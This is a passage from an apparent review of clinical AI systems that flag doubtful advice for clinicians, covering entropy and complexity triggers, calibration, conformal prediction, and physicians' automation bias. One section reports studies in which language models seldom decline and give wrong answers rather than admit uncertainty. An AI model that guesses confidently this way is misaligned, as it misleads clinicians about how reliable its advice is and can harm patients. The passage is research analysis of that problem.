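| Criteria across documents | 90 | 36 | 18 | 7 (7.8%) |

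Half of the mismatches with specialists on the hardest questions were answers that the record could support. The rate of clinically significant errors was about the same on these questions as on easier ones, although the counts are small. Per question, a trigger that flagged the hardest questions would therefore have found many more mismatches but hardly any more clinically significant errors.

The length of a patient's record is a separate source of difficulty. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 1,500 decisions drawn from the records of 976 pregnancies. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the relevant facts and once with the woman's full history up to that point. With the full history, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, and by 8 to 23 percentage points for the others. The patient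 and the question were the same both times, so the models must have had trouble finding or using the relevant facts among everything else. Accuracy also fell as the histories got longer.

Moll and colleagues found that a better search method reduces this effect. From the shortest records to the longest, agreement with the specialists fell by 26.5 percentage points for a system that searched the record once and by 7.1 points for one that searched step by step. The group with the longest records contained only ten patients.

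A long record does not have to mean a complex patient. The pregnancy histories contained an average of 479 laboratory tests before each decision, including many that any pregnant woman might have. A patient who takes eleven drugs but has just arrived at an unfamiliar hospital may have almost no record there. If record length is the problem, the system can count the words it is about to process and does not need to count diseases.

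### Patients with more conditions or more drugs

The best direct test of how the number of conditions affects accuracy uses simulated patients. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built cases with one to four conditions each and asked six language models to name all of them. One set of cases came from a dataset of symptoms and diagnoses, with 200 patients for each number of conditions. Given the full record, Gemini 3.8 Flash named exactly the right set of conditions for 76% of patients with one condition, 23% with two, 4% with three and none with four.

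Some decline is inevitable, because the model has more chances to make a mistake on a longer list, but the actual decline was much steeper than independent mistakes would produce. If the model had a 76% chance of getting each condition right, independently of the others, it would name the full set for 58% of patients with two conditions, 44% with three and 33% with four.

Still, the result depends on what counts as success. When the models had to question a simulated patient, they were more likely to name at least one true condition if the patient had more conditions, since there were more correct answers. A system that only had to suggest a plausible first diagnosis could therefore look more accurate in complex patients.

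The records also contained enough information to do much better. Kesmen and colleagues report that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, recovered 79% to 99% of the full sets, whatever the number of conditions. Simulated cases follow regular rules, which may have made them easier than real patients. But the comparison suggests that much of the decline came from how language models handle several diagnoses at once, and that a different kind of model might not show the same decline.

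The number of drugs a patient takes also affects some models more than others. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, gave language models the medication histories of 200 simulated patients and asked them to list the drugs each patient was currently taking. Pator measured recall, the share of current drugs that the model listed. For Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, recall fell from 0.96 for patients on one drug to 0.24 for patients on eleven. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell to about 0.80 for patients on ten or more. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it stayed close to perfect up to sixteen drugs, the most that any patient took.

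The number of years in a patient's history did not affect any model's performance. Pator concludes that the small models had trouble writing out a long list, not reading a long record. The figure of 0.24 may rest on few patients, since half of all patients took five drugs or fewer, but the contrast with the largest model is clear. A trigger that fired at ten drugs would have caught many of Mistral's failures, but Llama 3.3 had almost none to catch.

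If some patients were inherently hard, a model that failed on one decision about a patient should be more likely to fail on the next. Xiang and colleagues checked this in 240 women with two decisions each. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, got the second decision right 61% of the time after getting the first right, and 49% after getting it wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, got the second decision right 67% of the time either way. So some patients seem to have been consistently harder for Haiku but not for Gemini, even though Gemini still got a third of the second decisions wrong.

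Models that predict risk from structured data are not consistently less accurate for complex patients either. *Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model* reports similar performance in people with no cardiometabolic disease and people with one. The early warning model for older adults mentioned above was built specifically for people with at least two chronic diseases, and everyone in the study met that criterion. Its AUROC was 0.85, and 0.83 in later patients.

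### Why a risk model ranks sicker patients less well

One result does look like direct support for premise 1. Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, developed a model that estimates a heart patient's risk of death or an unplanned cardiac admission within two years of a clinic visit. Its AUROC was 0.77 over almost 200,000 visits, but lower in every group of sicker or older patients that they examined:

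| Group | Share with an event | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 17% | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| High blood pressure | 23% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Aged 70 or over | 25% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Severe kidney disease | 42% | 0.74 | 0.20 |

But the AUROC can be lower within a group of patients even if the model is just as good for them. The AUROC measures ranking, and ranking is easier when patients differ a lot. Across the whole clinic, the model often ranks someone with advanced heart failure against someone with a harmless murmur. Among patients who all have heart failure, the differences are smaller.

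Suppose a clinic has 100 patients whose risk is 10% and 100 whose risk is 40%, and a model gives every patient the correct figure. Ten low-risk and 40 high-risk patients will have an event, and 90 low-risk and 60 high-risk patients will not. If we randomly pick one patient with an event and one without, the chance that the first is high-risk and the second low-risk is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The two have the same predicted risk in another 44% of pairs, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Among the high-risk patients alone, the predictions are unchanged and still correct, but the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because everyone has the same predicted risk.

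The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0, so lower is better. It also gets worse in the sicker groups, but Selder and colleagues attribute this largely to how common events are. A simple comparison supports this explanation. If a model gave every patient the group's average risk p, its Brier score would be p(1 − p), which is 0.14 for all patients and 0.24 for those with severe kidney disease. The real model's score was lower than this by about 15% for all patients, 18% for severe kidney disease, and 12% for heart failure. By this standard, the model was about as helpful in the sicker groups as in the clinic as a whole.

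A doctor might not find that reassuring, because an outcome that happens to 42% of patients is harder to predict than one that happens to 17%, and the advice will be wrong more often. But entropy already captures this uncertainty, rising from 0.66 bits at a 17% risk to 0.98 bits at 42%. A system with an entropy trigger would already flag many of these patients, and a complexity score would mostly flag them again.

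### Complexity and entropy together

A complexity score is most useful where it disagrees with entropy. The four possible combinations look like this for a model that diagnoses pneumonia and heart failure:

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple patient** | A healthy 30-year-old with fever, a cough and obvious pneumonia on the X-ray. Neither score triggers a flag. | A healthy 30-year-old with a cough and a borderline X-ray. Only entropy triggers a flag. |
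| **Complex patient** | The 78-year-old, with a 0.97 probability of heart failure and 0.03 of pneumonia. Only complexity triggers a flag. | The 78-year-old, with a 0.55 probability of pneumonia. Both scores trigger a flag. |

Complexity cannot replace entropy because a list of diseases or drugs would not show that the 30-year-old's borderline X-ray is hard to read. For the 78-year-old with a 0.55 probability of pneumonia, complexity adds no new warning, though it might help explain the uncertainty to the clinician.

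In the remaining case, the patient is complex and the model is certain. The model will often be right. If the woman has had four admissions for heart failure, with the same swollen legs and the same blood results each time, her long history is a good reason for confidence, and flagging cases like hers would teach staff to ignore the flag.

But a model can also be certain because it has stopped looking for other conditions. Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 simulated patients with two equally severe conditions and opened each consultation with symptoms of one of them. The model found that condition about twice as often as the other, and its most common final answer named the first without the second. When the researchers replaced two of the opening symptoms with ones that both conditions shared, the model found the second condition 51% of the time instead of 37%, so it could recognise the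 condition when given evidence of it. Making it ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. For patients with four conditions, it had found an average of 1.9 of them after twenty questions.

For example, the model might correctly diagnose the 78-year-old's heart failure but miss the underlying pneumonia. If it made the same mistake every time, its semantic entropy would be zero. Measuring variation would also miss errors in Pator's medication lists. For patients on many drugs, the small model's lists were mostly incomplete rather than invented, and at Pator's sampling temperature of zero, repeated runs would give much the same incomplete list. The number of drugs a patient takes would be a better warning than any measure of how much the lists varied.

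The treatment can also be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, as may have happened with the sepsis alert in Nevada. A complexity score might catch such a case, but a specific rule linking dialysis to fluids would catch it more reliably and could show the clinician what was wrong.

How much a complexity score adds therefore depends on how many of a model's confident answers about complex patients are wrong. The studies above don't report this, because they measured accuracy against complexity without sorting the answers by entropy. Even a clear difference in accuracy between simple and complex patients might not justify a flag. If a model's confident answers were wrong for 5% of simple patients and 10% of complex ones, nine out of ten flags on confident answers about complex patients would be on correct advice.

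### Refitting the score for each model

A ready-made index is unlikely to be the right complexity score, because its weights are based on how strongly each condition predicts death. In the modified Cambridge score, a recent cancer has nine times the weight of chronic kidney disease, but kidney disease may well matter more for advice about fluids or drug doses. The weights would have to come from the errors of the model the hospital uses.

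Those errors can change with any model update. The ten-drug trigger that suits Mistral-7B would be useless for Llama 3.3, and Mistral's results also depended on how the software presented the record. When Pator replaced the raw data with plain English sentences that listed current drugs first, Mistral's average recall rose from 0.67 to 0.90. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models now available, so a threshold taken from them could already be out of date.

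In a risk model, the complexity score is often more useful as an input than as a trigger. If the model's predictions are consistently too high or too low for complex patients, its developers can correct them by adding complexity as an input. *Scoping review of the use of multimorbidity variables* describes a cardiovascular model whose developers added the Charlson index. The model ranked men slightly better and women no better, but its predicted risks moved closer to the actual ones. Selder and colleagues' cardiology model already uses the number of drugs and diagnoses. Once a model has made full use of this information, the same counts should be of little further help in predicting where it goes wrong.

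With a language model, this kind of correction is harder, so a separate score is more useful. A hospital could test such a score by collecting past cases with known answers, marking the model's advice on each as right or wrong, and fitting a regression that predicts errors from entropy and complexity together. If complexity still predicts errors among cases with the same entropy, it should be included in the trigger, with its weight taken from the regression. The regression should also include the type of question and the length of the record, since the effect of either could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of complexity. The main difficulty is getting enough complex cases with answers that experts accept. In the myeloma study, specialists agreed less as the questions got harder, so it is hardest to establish that the model was wrong in the cases that matter most for fitting the score.

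## Setting the trigger and counting what it misses

A score becomes a trigger once a hospital chooses a threshold for it. If s(x) is the score for patient x and τ is the threshold, the rule is:

- If s(x) ≤ τ, the system shows its advice.
- If s(x) > τ, it withholds the advice and hands the decision to the clinician.

Lechuga López and colleagues use this rule with entropy as the score, but it works the same way with a complexity score or a regression that combines the two. Premise 2 requires advice above the threshold to be wrong much more often than advice below it. A hospital can check this by counting the errors on each side.

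### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Suppose a system advises on 1,000 patients and the trigger flags 200 of them. The advice is wrong for 25% of the flagged patients and 5% of the rest:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 |

If the system withholds the flagged advice, its coverage is 80%, and the error rate among patients who still get advice falls from 9% to 5%. The score carries information, since the trigger catches 50 of the 90 errors and flagging 200 patients at random would catch only about 18. But the trigger misses 40 errors, and three out of four flags are on correct advice.

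Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other. Suppose the advice is wrong for 40% of the 50 patients with the highest scores, 20% of the next 150, 10% of the next 200 and about 3% of the remaining 600:

| Patients flagged | Coverage | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct advice flagged | Error rate in the advice still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 20 | 70 | 30 | 7.4% |
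| 200 | 80% | 50 | 40 | 150 | 5.0% |
| 400 | 60% | 70 | 20 | 330 | 3.3% |

Raising the number of flags from 50 to 200 adds five handovers for each extra error caught, and raising it from 200 to 400 adds ten. A hospital that considers one caught error worth eight handovers should therefore stop at 200. This assumes clinicians fix every error they receive and leave correct advice alone. If they fix only half the errors, each fix takes twice as many handovers.

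Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A useless score produces a flat line at 9%, because withholding advice at random doesn't change the error rate. A perfect score would flag exactly the 90 wrong recommendations, so the curve would reach zero at 91% coverage. The area under the curve summarises the score's performance over all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

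### The same count in intensive care

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, carried out this count on 1,000 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Their model predicted whether each patient would stay for more than 72 hours, and it was wrong for 222 of them. The trigger withheld 235 predictions:

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 81 | 154 |
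| Shown | 141 | 624 |

The error rate was 34.5% among the 235 withheld predictions and 18.4% among the others. Withholding the same number at random would have caught about 52 errors, so the trigger did better than chance, but it missed 64% of the errors.

Yu and colleagues designed a score that combined the model's confidence with the quality of its explanations and its agreement with guidelines. The last two hardly varied between patients, and confidence alone would have caught 82 errors, compared with 81 for the full score. When the researchers fitted the weights to data, all the weight went to confidence. With two possible outcomes, confidence and entropy rank patients identically, so the score was in effect an entropy trigger with a threshold of roughly 0.86 bits.

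Three patients show the trigger's limits. The model gave the same 43% probability of a long stay to a 94-year-old with normal kidney function and to a 59-year-old with severely abnormal kidney results who needed drugs to support blood pressure. The trigger withheld both predictions of a short stay, one right and one wrong, and no threshold could have separated them. A 77-year-old with eight recorded diagnoses but normal vital signs had a 22% probability. The system showed its prediction of a short stay, which was wrong. A complexity score might have flagged this patient, but it would also have flagged others with eight diagnoses who left on time.

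### Calibration and the errors it predicts

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answer for each of 100 patients, it should be right for roughly 80 of them.

By this standard, most of the 141 missed errors above were to be expected. The model's average confidence in the 765 predictions it showed was 82%, which implies about 138 errors, so the model was about as reliable as its probabilities indicated. Catching many more of the errors at the same coverage would require a model with more information about the patients.

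The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 93% of the time, while 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 percentage points.

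A low ECE does not guarantee a good trigger. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but all its predictions would have the same entropy, so no threshold could separate the wrong ones from the right ones. A model can also be overconfident everywhere and still give its wrong predictions higher entropy than its correct ones, in which case the hospital only has to move the threshold. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. With two outcomes, this leaves the order of the entropies unchanged, so it cannot improve the choice of patients to flag.

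### Entropy and rare conditions

Lechuga López and colleagues ran the most direct test of the entropy rule on diagnoses. The drop in AUROC described earlier for one of their models appeared in all five that they trained to recognise the 25 conditions. The selective AUROC is the average among the remaining patients as the entropy threshold withholds more and more predictions:

| Model | Data | AUROC with nothing withheld | Selective AUROC |
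|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Records | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| ResNet-34 | X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MeTra | Both | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse | Both | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse | Both | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, reweighted | Both | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Lechuga López and colleagues blame the drop on confident errors on rare conditions, which are not apparent from the usual overall expected calibration error (ECE). MedFuse's overall ECE was only 2.1 points, but it was 49.2 among patients who had the condition in question and 8.9 among those who did not. Withholding predictions helped less or did harm where the calibration error among affected patients was larger.

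A well-calibrated model can also score badly on this measure, so the figure of 49.2 does not necessarily indicate poor calibration. If 6% of patients have a disease and the model gives everyone a 6% probability, its overall ECE is zero, but the gap between prediction and truth among patients who have the disease is 94 points. A large gap can therefore occur because the condition is rare and hard to detect.

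As with the cardiology model, the AUROC can also fall just because the remaining patients have more similar risks, even when errors become rarer. Suppose a model correctly gives 900 patients a 2% risk and 100 patients a 30% risk. There are 48 cases, 30 of them in the smaller group, and the AUROC is 0.78. An entropy trigger withholds the predictions for the 100 higher-risk patients, who most need a second look, and refers them to the clinician. The AUROC for the remaining patients drops to 0.5, but if the model predicts "no disease" for anyone below 50%, its error rate falls from 4.8% to 2%.

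The fall from 0.739 to 0.705 shows that MedFuse was worse at identifying who had each condition among the patients the trigger left unflagged. It does not prove that the predictions for those patients were wrong more often. The 18 cases in the example's low-risk group remain unflagged, like the missed sepsis cases in Boston.

Giving rare conditions more weight in training helped less than the average of 0.764 suggests. The gains for individual conditions were mostly small and rarely statistically significant, and the overall ECE rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points. All the data came from one hospital. The reweighting results are therefore only weak evidence that better training would make an entropy trigger work.

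### Thresholds for unequal mistakes

Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm wrong advice would do. Suppose the 78-year-old woman has a 10% probability of a blood clot in her lung. The entropy is 0.469 bits, so a trigger set at 0.5 bits does not fire, and a system that gives the more likely answer reports "no clot". But a missed clot can kill her, whereas an unnecessary scan costs some money and exposes her to some radiation and a dose of contrast dye that may strain her kidneys.

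Suppose a missed clot is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. If p is the probability of a clot, leaving her unscanned has an expected cost of 49p and scanning her has an expected cost of 1 − p. Scanning is better whenever 1 − p < 49p, which means whenever p is above 2%. More generally, a doctor should act when p exceeds

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

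The woman's 10% probability is five times the 2% threshold at which a scan becomes worthwhile. The choice is closest at that threshold, where the entropy is only 0.14 bits. Entropy peaks at 50%, where the scan is obviously right.

Adding a third option turns this into a rule for handing over. Let h be the expected cost of a handover, including the clinician's time and the harm from any mistakes the clinician makes:

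| Option | Expected cost | Cost at p = 10% and h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advise against a scan | 49p | 4.9 |
| Advise a scan | 1 − p | 0.9 |
| Hand over | h | 0.5 |

The system should hand over when h is the smallest of the three, which happens when p lies between h/49 and 1 − h. If h is 0.5, that range is about 1% to 50%. If each mistake instead had a penalty of 1 and a handover had a penalty of 0.1, the system should hand over between 10% and 90%, which is equivalent to flagging any entropy above 0.469 bits.

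An entropy threshold is therefore a special case, correct when both mistakes are equally harmful. It cannot make the trigger fire only between 1% and 50%, because 1% and 99% have the same entropy, so a trigger that fires just above 1% must keep firing until 99%. The better rule is hard to apply because h is hard to know. Using a single value for h assumes that clinicians are equally good with every patient, so learning-to-defer methods try to estimate their accuracy case by case.

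Two of the systems described earlier already do part of this. Shashikumar and colleagues report that the original COMPOSER raised its sepsis alarm at a score of 0.6, and that its successor sends cases scoring from 0.5 to 0.75 for a closer look. This range surrounds the score at which the decision changes. If the scores were probabilities, an entropy trigger that covered the range up to 0.75 would also have to cover scores down to 0.25, including many patients far below the alarm level.

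Kang and colleagues also tried reviewing only the segments of sleep recordings where the software's uncertainty had clinical consequences. Reviewers skipped segments where the uncertainty was between wakefulness and the lightest sleep, which experts also confuse, and checked those where it was between stages such as dreaming and deep sleep. Agreement with the reference scoring averaged about 0.64, compared with 0.54 when they reviewed every flagged segment. For the patient whose agreement had dropped to 0.15 after full review, agreement was 0.70 with the limited review.

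### Guaranteeing an error rate

A hospital may prefer to fix an acceptable error rate and use past data to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues tried this with 500 patients whose outcomes they knew. They tested 26 confidence levels and chose the lowest one at which a statistical test showed that the error rate was within the limit. The test allowed at most a 5% chance of approving a threshold whose true error rate exceeded that limit.

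For long-stay predictions with an error budget of 20%, in half of the random samples no threshold passed, and average coverage was only 15%. The original trigger had 77% coverage and an error rate of 18.4%, which is within the budget, but a sample of 500 patients was too small to establish this reliably. More patients would allow higher coverage.

For predictions of death in hospital, the method approved thresholds at a 10% error budget with 86% to 97% coverage. But only about 9% to 11% of patients in the main datasets died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have met the budget or come close while missing every death. Like entropy, a guarantee on the error rate treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad.

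### Conformal prediction and complex patients

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. Instead of one diagnosis, the system produces a list designed to contain the true diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect n patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers did not use in training.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the truth was surprising to the model.
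3. Put the n results in order and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to heart failure, 0.35 to pneumonia and 0.10 to COPD as the 78-year-old's main problem. The list then contains heart failure and pneumonia. The system can be set to give advice when the list has exactly one diagnosis and hand over when it has several or none, so this woman's case would go to the clinician.

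On average, at least 90% of the lists will contain the true diagnosis, even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same population under the same conditions. It can fail if the model is moved to another hospital or the mix of patients changes, and updating the model requires recalculating q.

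The 90% guarantee covers the lists for all patients taken together, not the smaller group who receive advice. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and two possible diagnoses, and 900 of the lists contain the true one. For 500 patients, the list contains both diagnoses and cannot be wrong. All 100 failures must therefore be among the other 500, whose lists contain a single diagnosis. These are the patients the system advises, so 20% of its advice is wrong even though the guarantee has held.

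It does not protect complex patients as a group either. If the lists are right for 95% of 800 simple patients and 70% of 200 complex ones, that is 760 and 140 patients, which again makes 900 out of 1,000. Yet the lists are wrong six times as often for complex patients, at 30% compared with 5%.

The remedy is to calculate q separately for complex patients, which researchers call Mondrian conformal prediction. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* uses this method in the model that refers uncertain sepsis cases to clinicians. If complex patients are harder for the model, their lists will be longer and the system will hand over more of them. The hospital must also define the group in advance and find enough past patients who belong to it. With fewer than nine, a 90% guarantee requires listing every possible diagnosis. A guarantee for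 complex patients as a group also still allows a higher failure rate among some of them, such as those on dialysis.

### Language models that rarely decline

With a language model, a hospital could skip the calculation and tell the model to decline when it is unsure. Matheson and colleagues gave models this instruction in their study of heart-procedure records. The models declined only 43 of 4,214 questions, about 1%, while 9% of their responses were wrong. They declined more often on harder questions, from 0.2% on the easiest type to 4.9% on the hardest, but accuracy fell from 96% to 62% over the same range. Even if every declined question would otherwise have produced an error, declining prevented only about one error in ten.

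Matheson and colleagues suggest that training is partly to blame. If a model earns credit for a correct answer and nothing for declining, guessing is always the better strategy. They propose using semantic entropy, along with how often human experts agree, to guide training and evaluation. They say a model trained to decline when unsure could leave those questions to a person. Two of the authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study and whose staff produced the reference answers.

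Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 language models on multiple-choice medical questions after removing the correct answer. The models could avoid a mistake only by choosing an option that declined to pick any of the diagnoses. On difficult published cases with three wrong answers, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 depended heavily on the wording of that option:

| Wording of the option | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
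|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | about 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

The last wording is closest to a handover, and when it was the alternative, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong diagnosis about 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues also measured the "humility deficit", the difference between how often models found the correct answer when it was present and how often they declined when it was absent. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the deficit generally widened with model size because larger models improved more at finding the right answer than at recognising its absence.

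Adding wrong options made this worse. As the number of wrong answers rose from one to three, the rate at which GPT-5.2 declined to answer fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. This matters for complex patients, because more diagnoses tend to be plausible for them. Newer models may do better, and removing the correct answer from an exam question is an artificial way to create doubt. Still, both sets of results are a reason to prefer a trigger that software computes separately over a simple instruction to the model.

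A model's rating of its own confidence has a similar problem, and one result that sounds widely applicable depends on such ratings. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen 2.5 produce diagnoses from old hospital records for 6,689 cardiovascular cases, and counted an "override" whenever a formula gave a diagnosis too low a score. The paper reports that a new scoring method cut the rate of clinician overrides from 87.6% to 33.3%, although no clinician reviewed any of the diagnoses.

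The formula combined the model's stated confidence, the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the diagnosis in the patient's record. The fall to 33.3% came after the researchers adjusted the formula and its thresholds. The override rate was 99.3% when the model's stated confidence was 70% to 79%, and 1.7% when it was 90% or more. The researchers describe the second figure as "near-complete clinical acceptance", but the score depended mainly on confidence, so a strong relationship between confidence and overrides was almost inevitable. The method also could not be used at the bedside in this form, because it needs the recorded diagnosis, which the clinician is still trying to reach. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula with physicians' decisions.

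### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER has gone further towards clinical use. It uses a form of conformal prediction to label some cases "indeterminate". Shashikumar and colleagues stored examples of patients with and without sepsis separately, which let them control how often the label appeared in each group. The label can result from an unusual patient, but also from missing tests or data-entry errors.

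In intensive care, COMPOSER labelled 25% to 28% of hourly assessments indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 12% to 14% for patients with sepsis. The rates in emergency departments were roughly half as high. Repeated assessment limits the harm from withholding a score, because new results may be available an hour later. Across the patient groups, a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had an indeterminate label at every assessment in the period when an alarm would have been useful.

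Shashikumar and colleagues suggest making the label more useful by giving the reason for it. A case with too many missing values could come with a recommendation to order the missing tests.

The hospital version seems to work differently. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that nurses see when the risk score passes a threshold. It mentions no message for indeterminate cases, so a nurse would apparently see nothing, just as for a low-risk patient. If so, the trigger suppresses doubtful alarms without referring the decision to anyone.

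Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments before and after the alert went live in December 2022. Mortality was 10.3% before the alert and 9.5% in the five months afterwards. Their model predicted 11.4% for those five months without the alert, giving an estimated benefit of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). More than half of that estimate depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The change was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study was not randomised.

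Even if the alert saved lives, the study cannot show that the indeterminate label was responsible. That would require comparing the same model with and without the label, but both departments used the version with it.

### Three zones for mammograms

A system for reading mammograms comes closer to an entropy-triggered override, because it advises radiologists to use their own judgement when its assessment is uncertain. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports results that the Harvard radiologist Manisha Bahl and her colleagues presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026. The system sorts its assessments into a "rule-in" zone of reliable positive results, a "rule-out" zone of reliable negative ones, and an uncertain zone.

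| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 93% or 95% | 94.6% |

Hall gives sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers found, as 93% in the summary and 95% in the article. Negative predictive value is the share of mammograms called clear that really were clear. There was no significant difference in specificity, the share of cancer-free women the readers correctly cleared, or AUROC.

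These are large improvements, but the test was unlike ordinary screening. A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that a third of the mammograms that unaided radiologists called clear came from women with cancer. In routine screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, that share would be well below 1%. The test set must have contained many more cancers than usual, and radiologists may behave differently when cancer is common.

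Hall also does not report how many mammograms fell into the uncertain zone or how accurately radiologists read them. The improvement could have come mostly from the other two zones, if radiologists followed the AI more readily when the system marked its result as reliable. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and for tests in more varied screening populations.

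## Automation bias and the display of lowered confidence

In the mildest form of the design, the system leaves its advice on the screen and lowers the confidence shown beside it. This helps only if clinicians who see the lower figure examine the case again, and then change their minds when the advice is wrong and keep to it when it is right. There are four possible results:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
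|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Good advice lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) calls over-reliance on a diagnostic system "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Other researchers call the rejection of good advice conservatism bias or algorithm aversion.

A physician who misses a pneumonia after following wrong advice does not show automation bias if they would have missed it anyway. Researchers measuring the bias therefore have to ask clinicians for their own answer before showing them the advice, or compare them with clinicians who did not get the advice.

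A useful flag must make clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. The share of advice they follow is a poor measure of this, because a display that made them suspicious of everything would reduce automation bias but also lead them to reject good advice.

### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

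Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations, compared with 90.5% with error-free ones.

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the overall gap between the groups. Only three of the six recommendations contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the results also include physicians who never saw the advice. However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come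 from the benefit of that advice and not from automation bias.

Experience with patients may not correct the error either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 self-reported physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the participant saw whether the patient recovered.

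In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
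| Rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for those with "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels was reasonable at first, because the physicians had no other information about the patients. But they gave their ratings after 60 outcomes, and the ratings still differed by about 20 points between two groups that had responded identically.

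Following the labels also made the mistake harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. In the second, the average physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and saw roughly 18 of them recover, which was enough to raise doubts about the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by that figure without comparing it with recovery among the untreated.

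Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial. They did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and real physicians would know far more about each patient. Still, the experiments suggest that clinicians may not notice an unreliable system from its results, which is one argument for having the system flag its own doubtful advice.

### Physicians who discounted good advice

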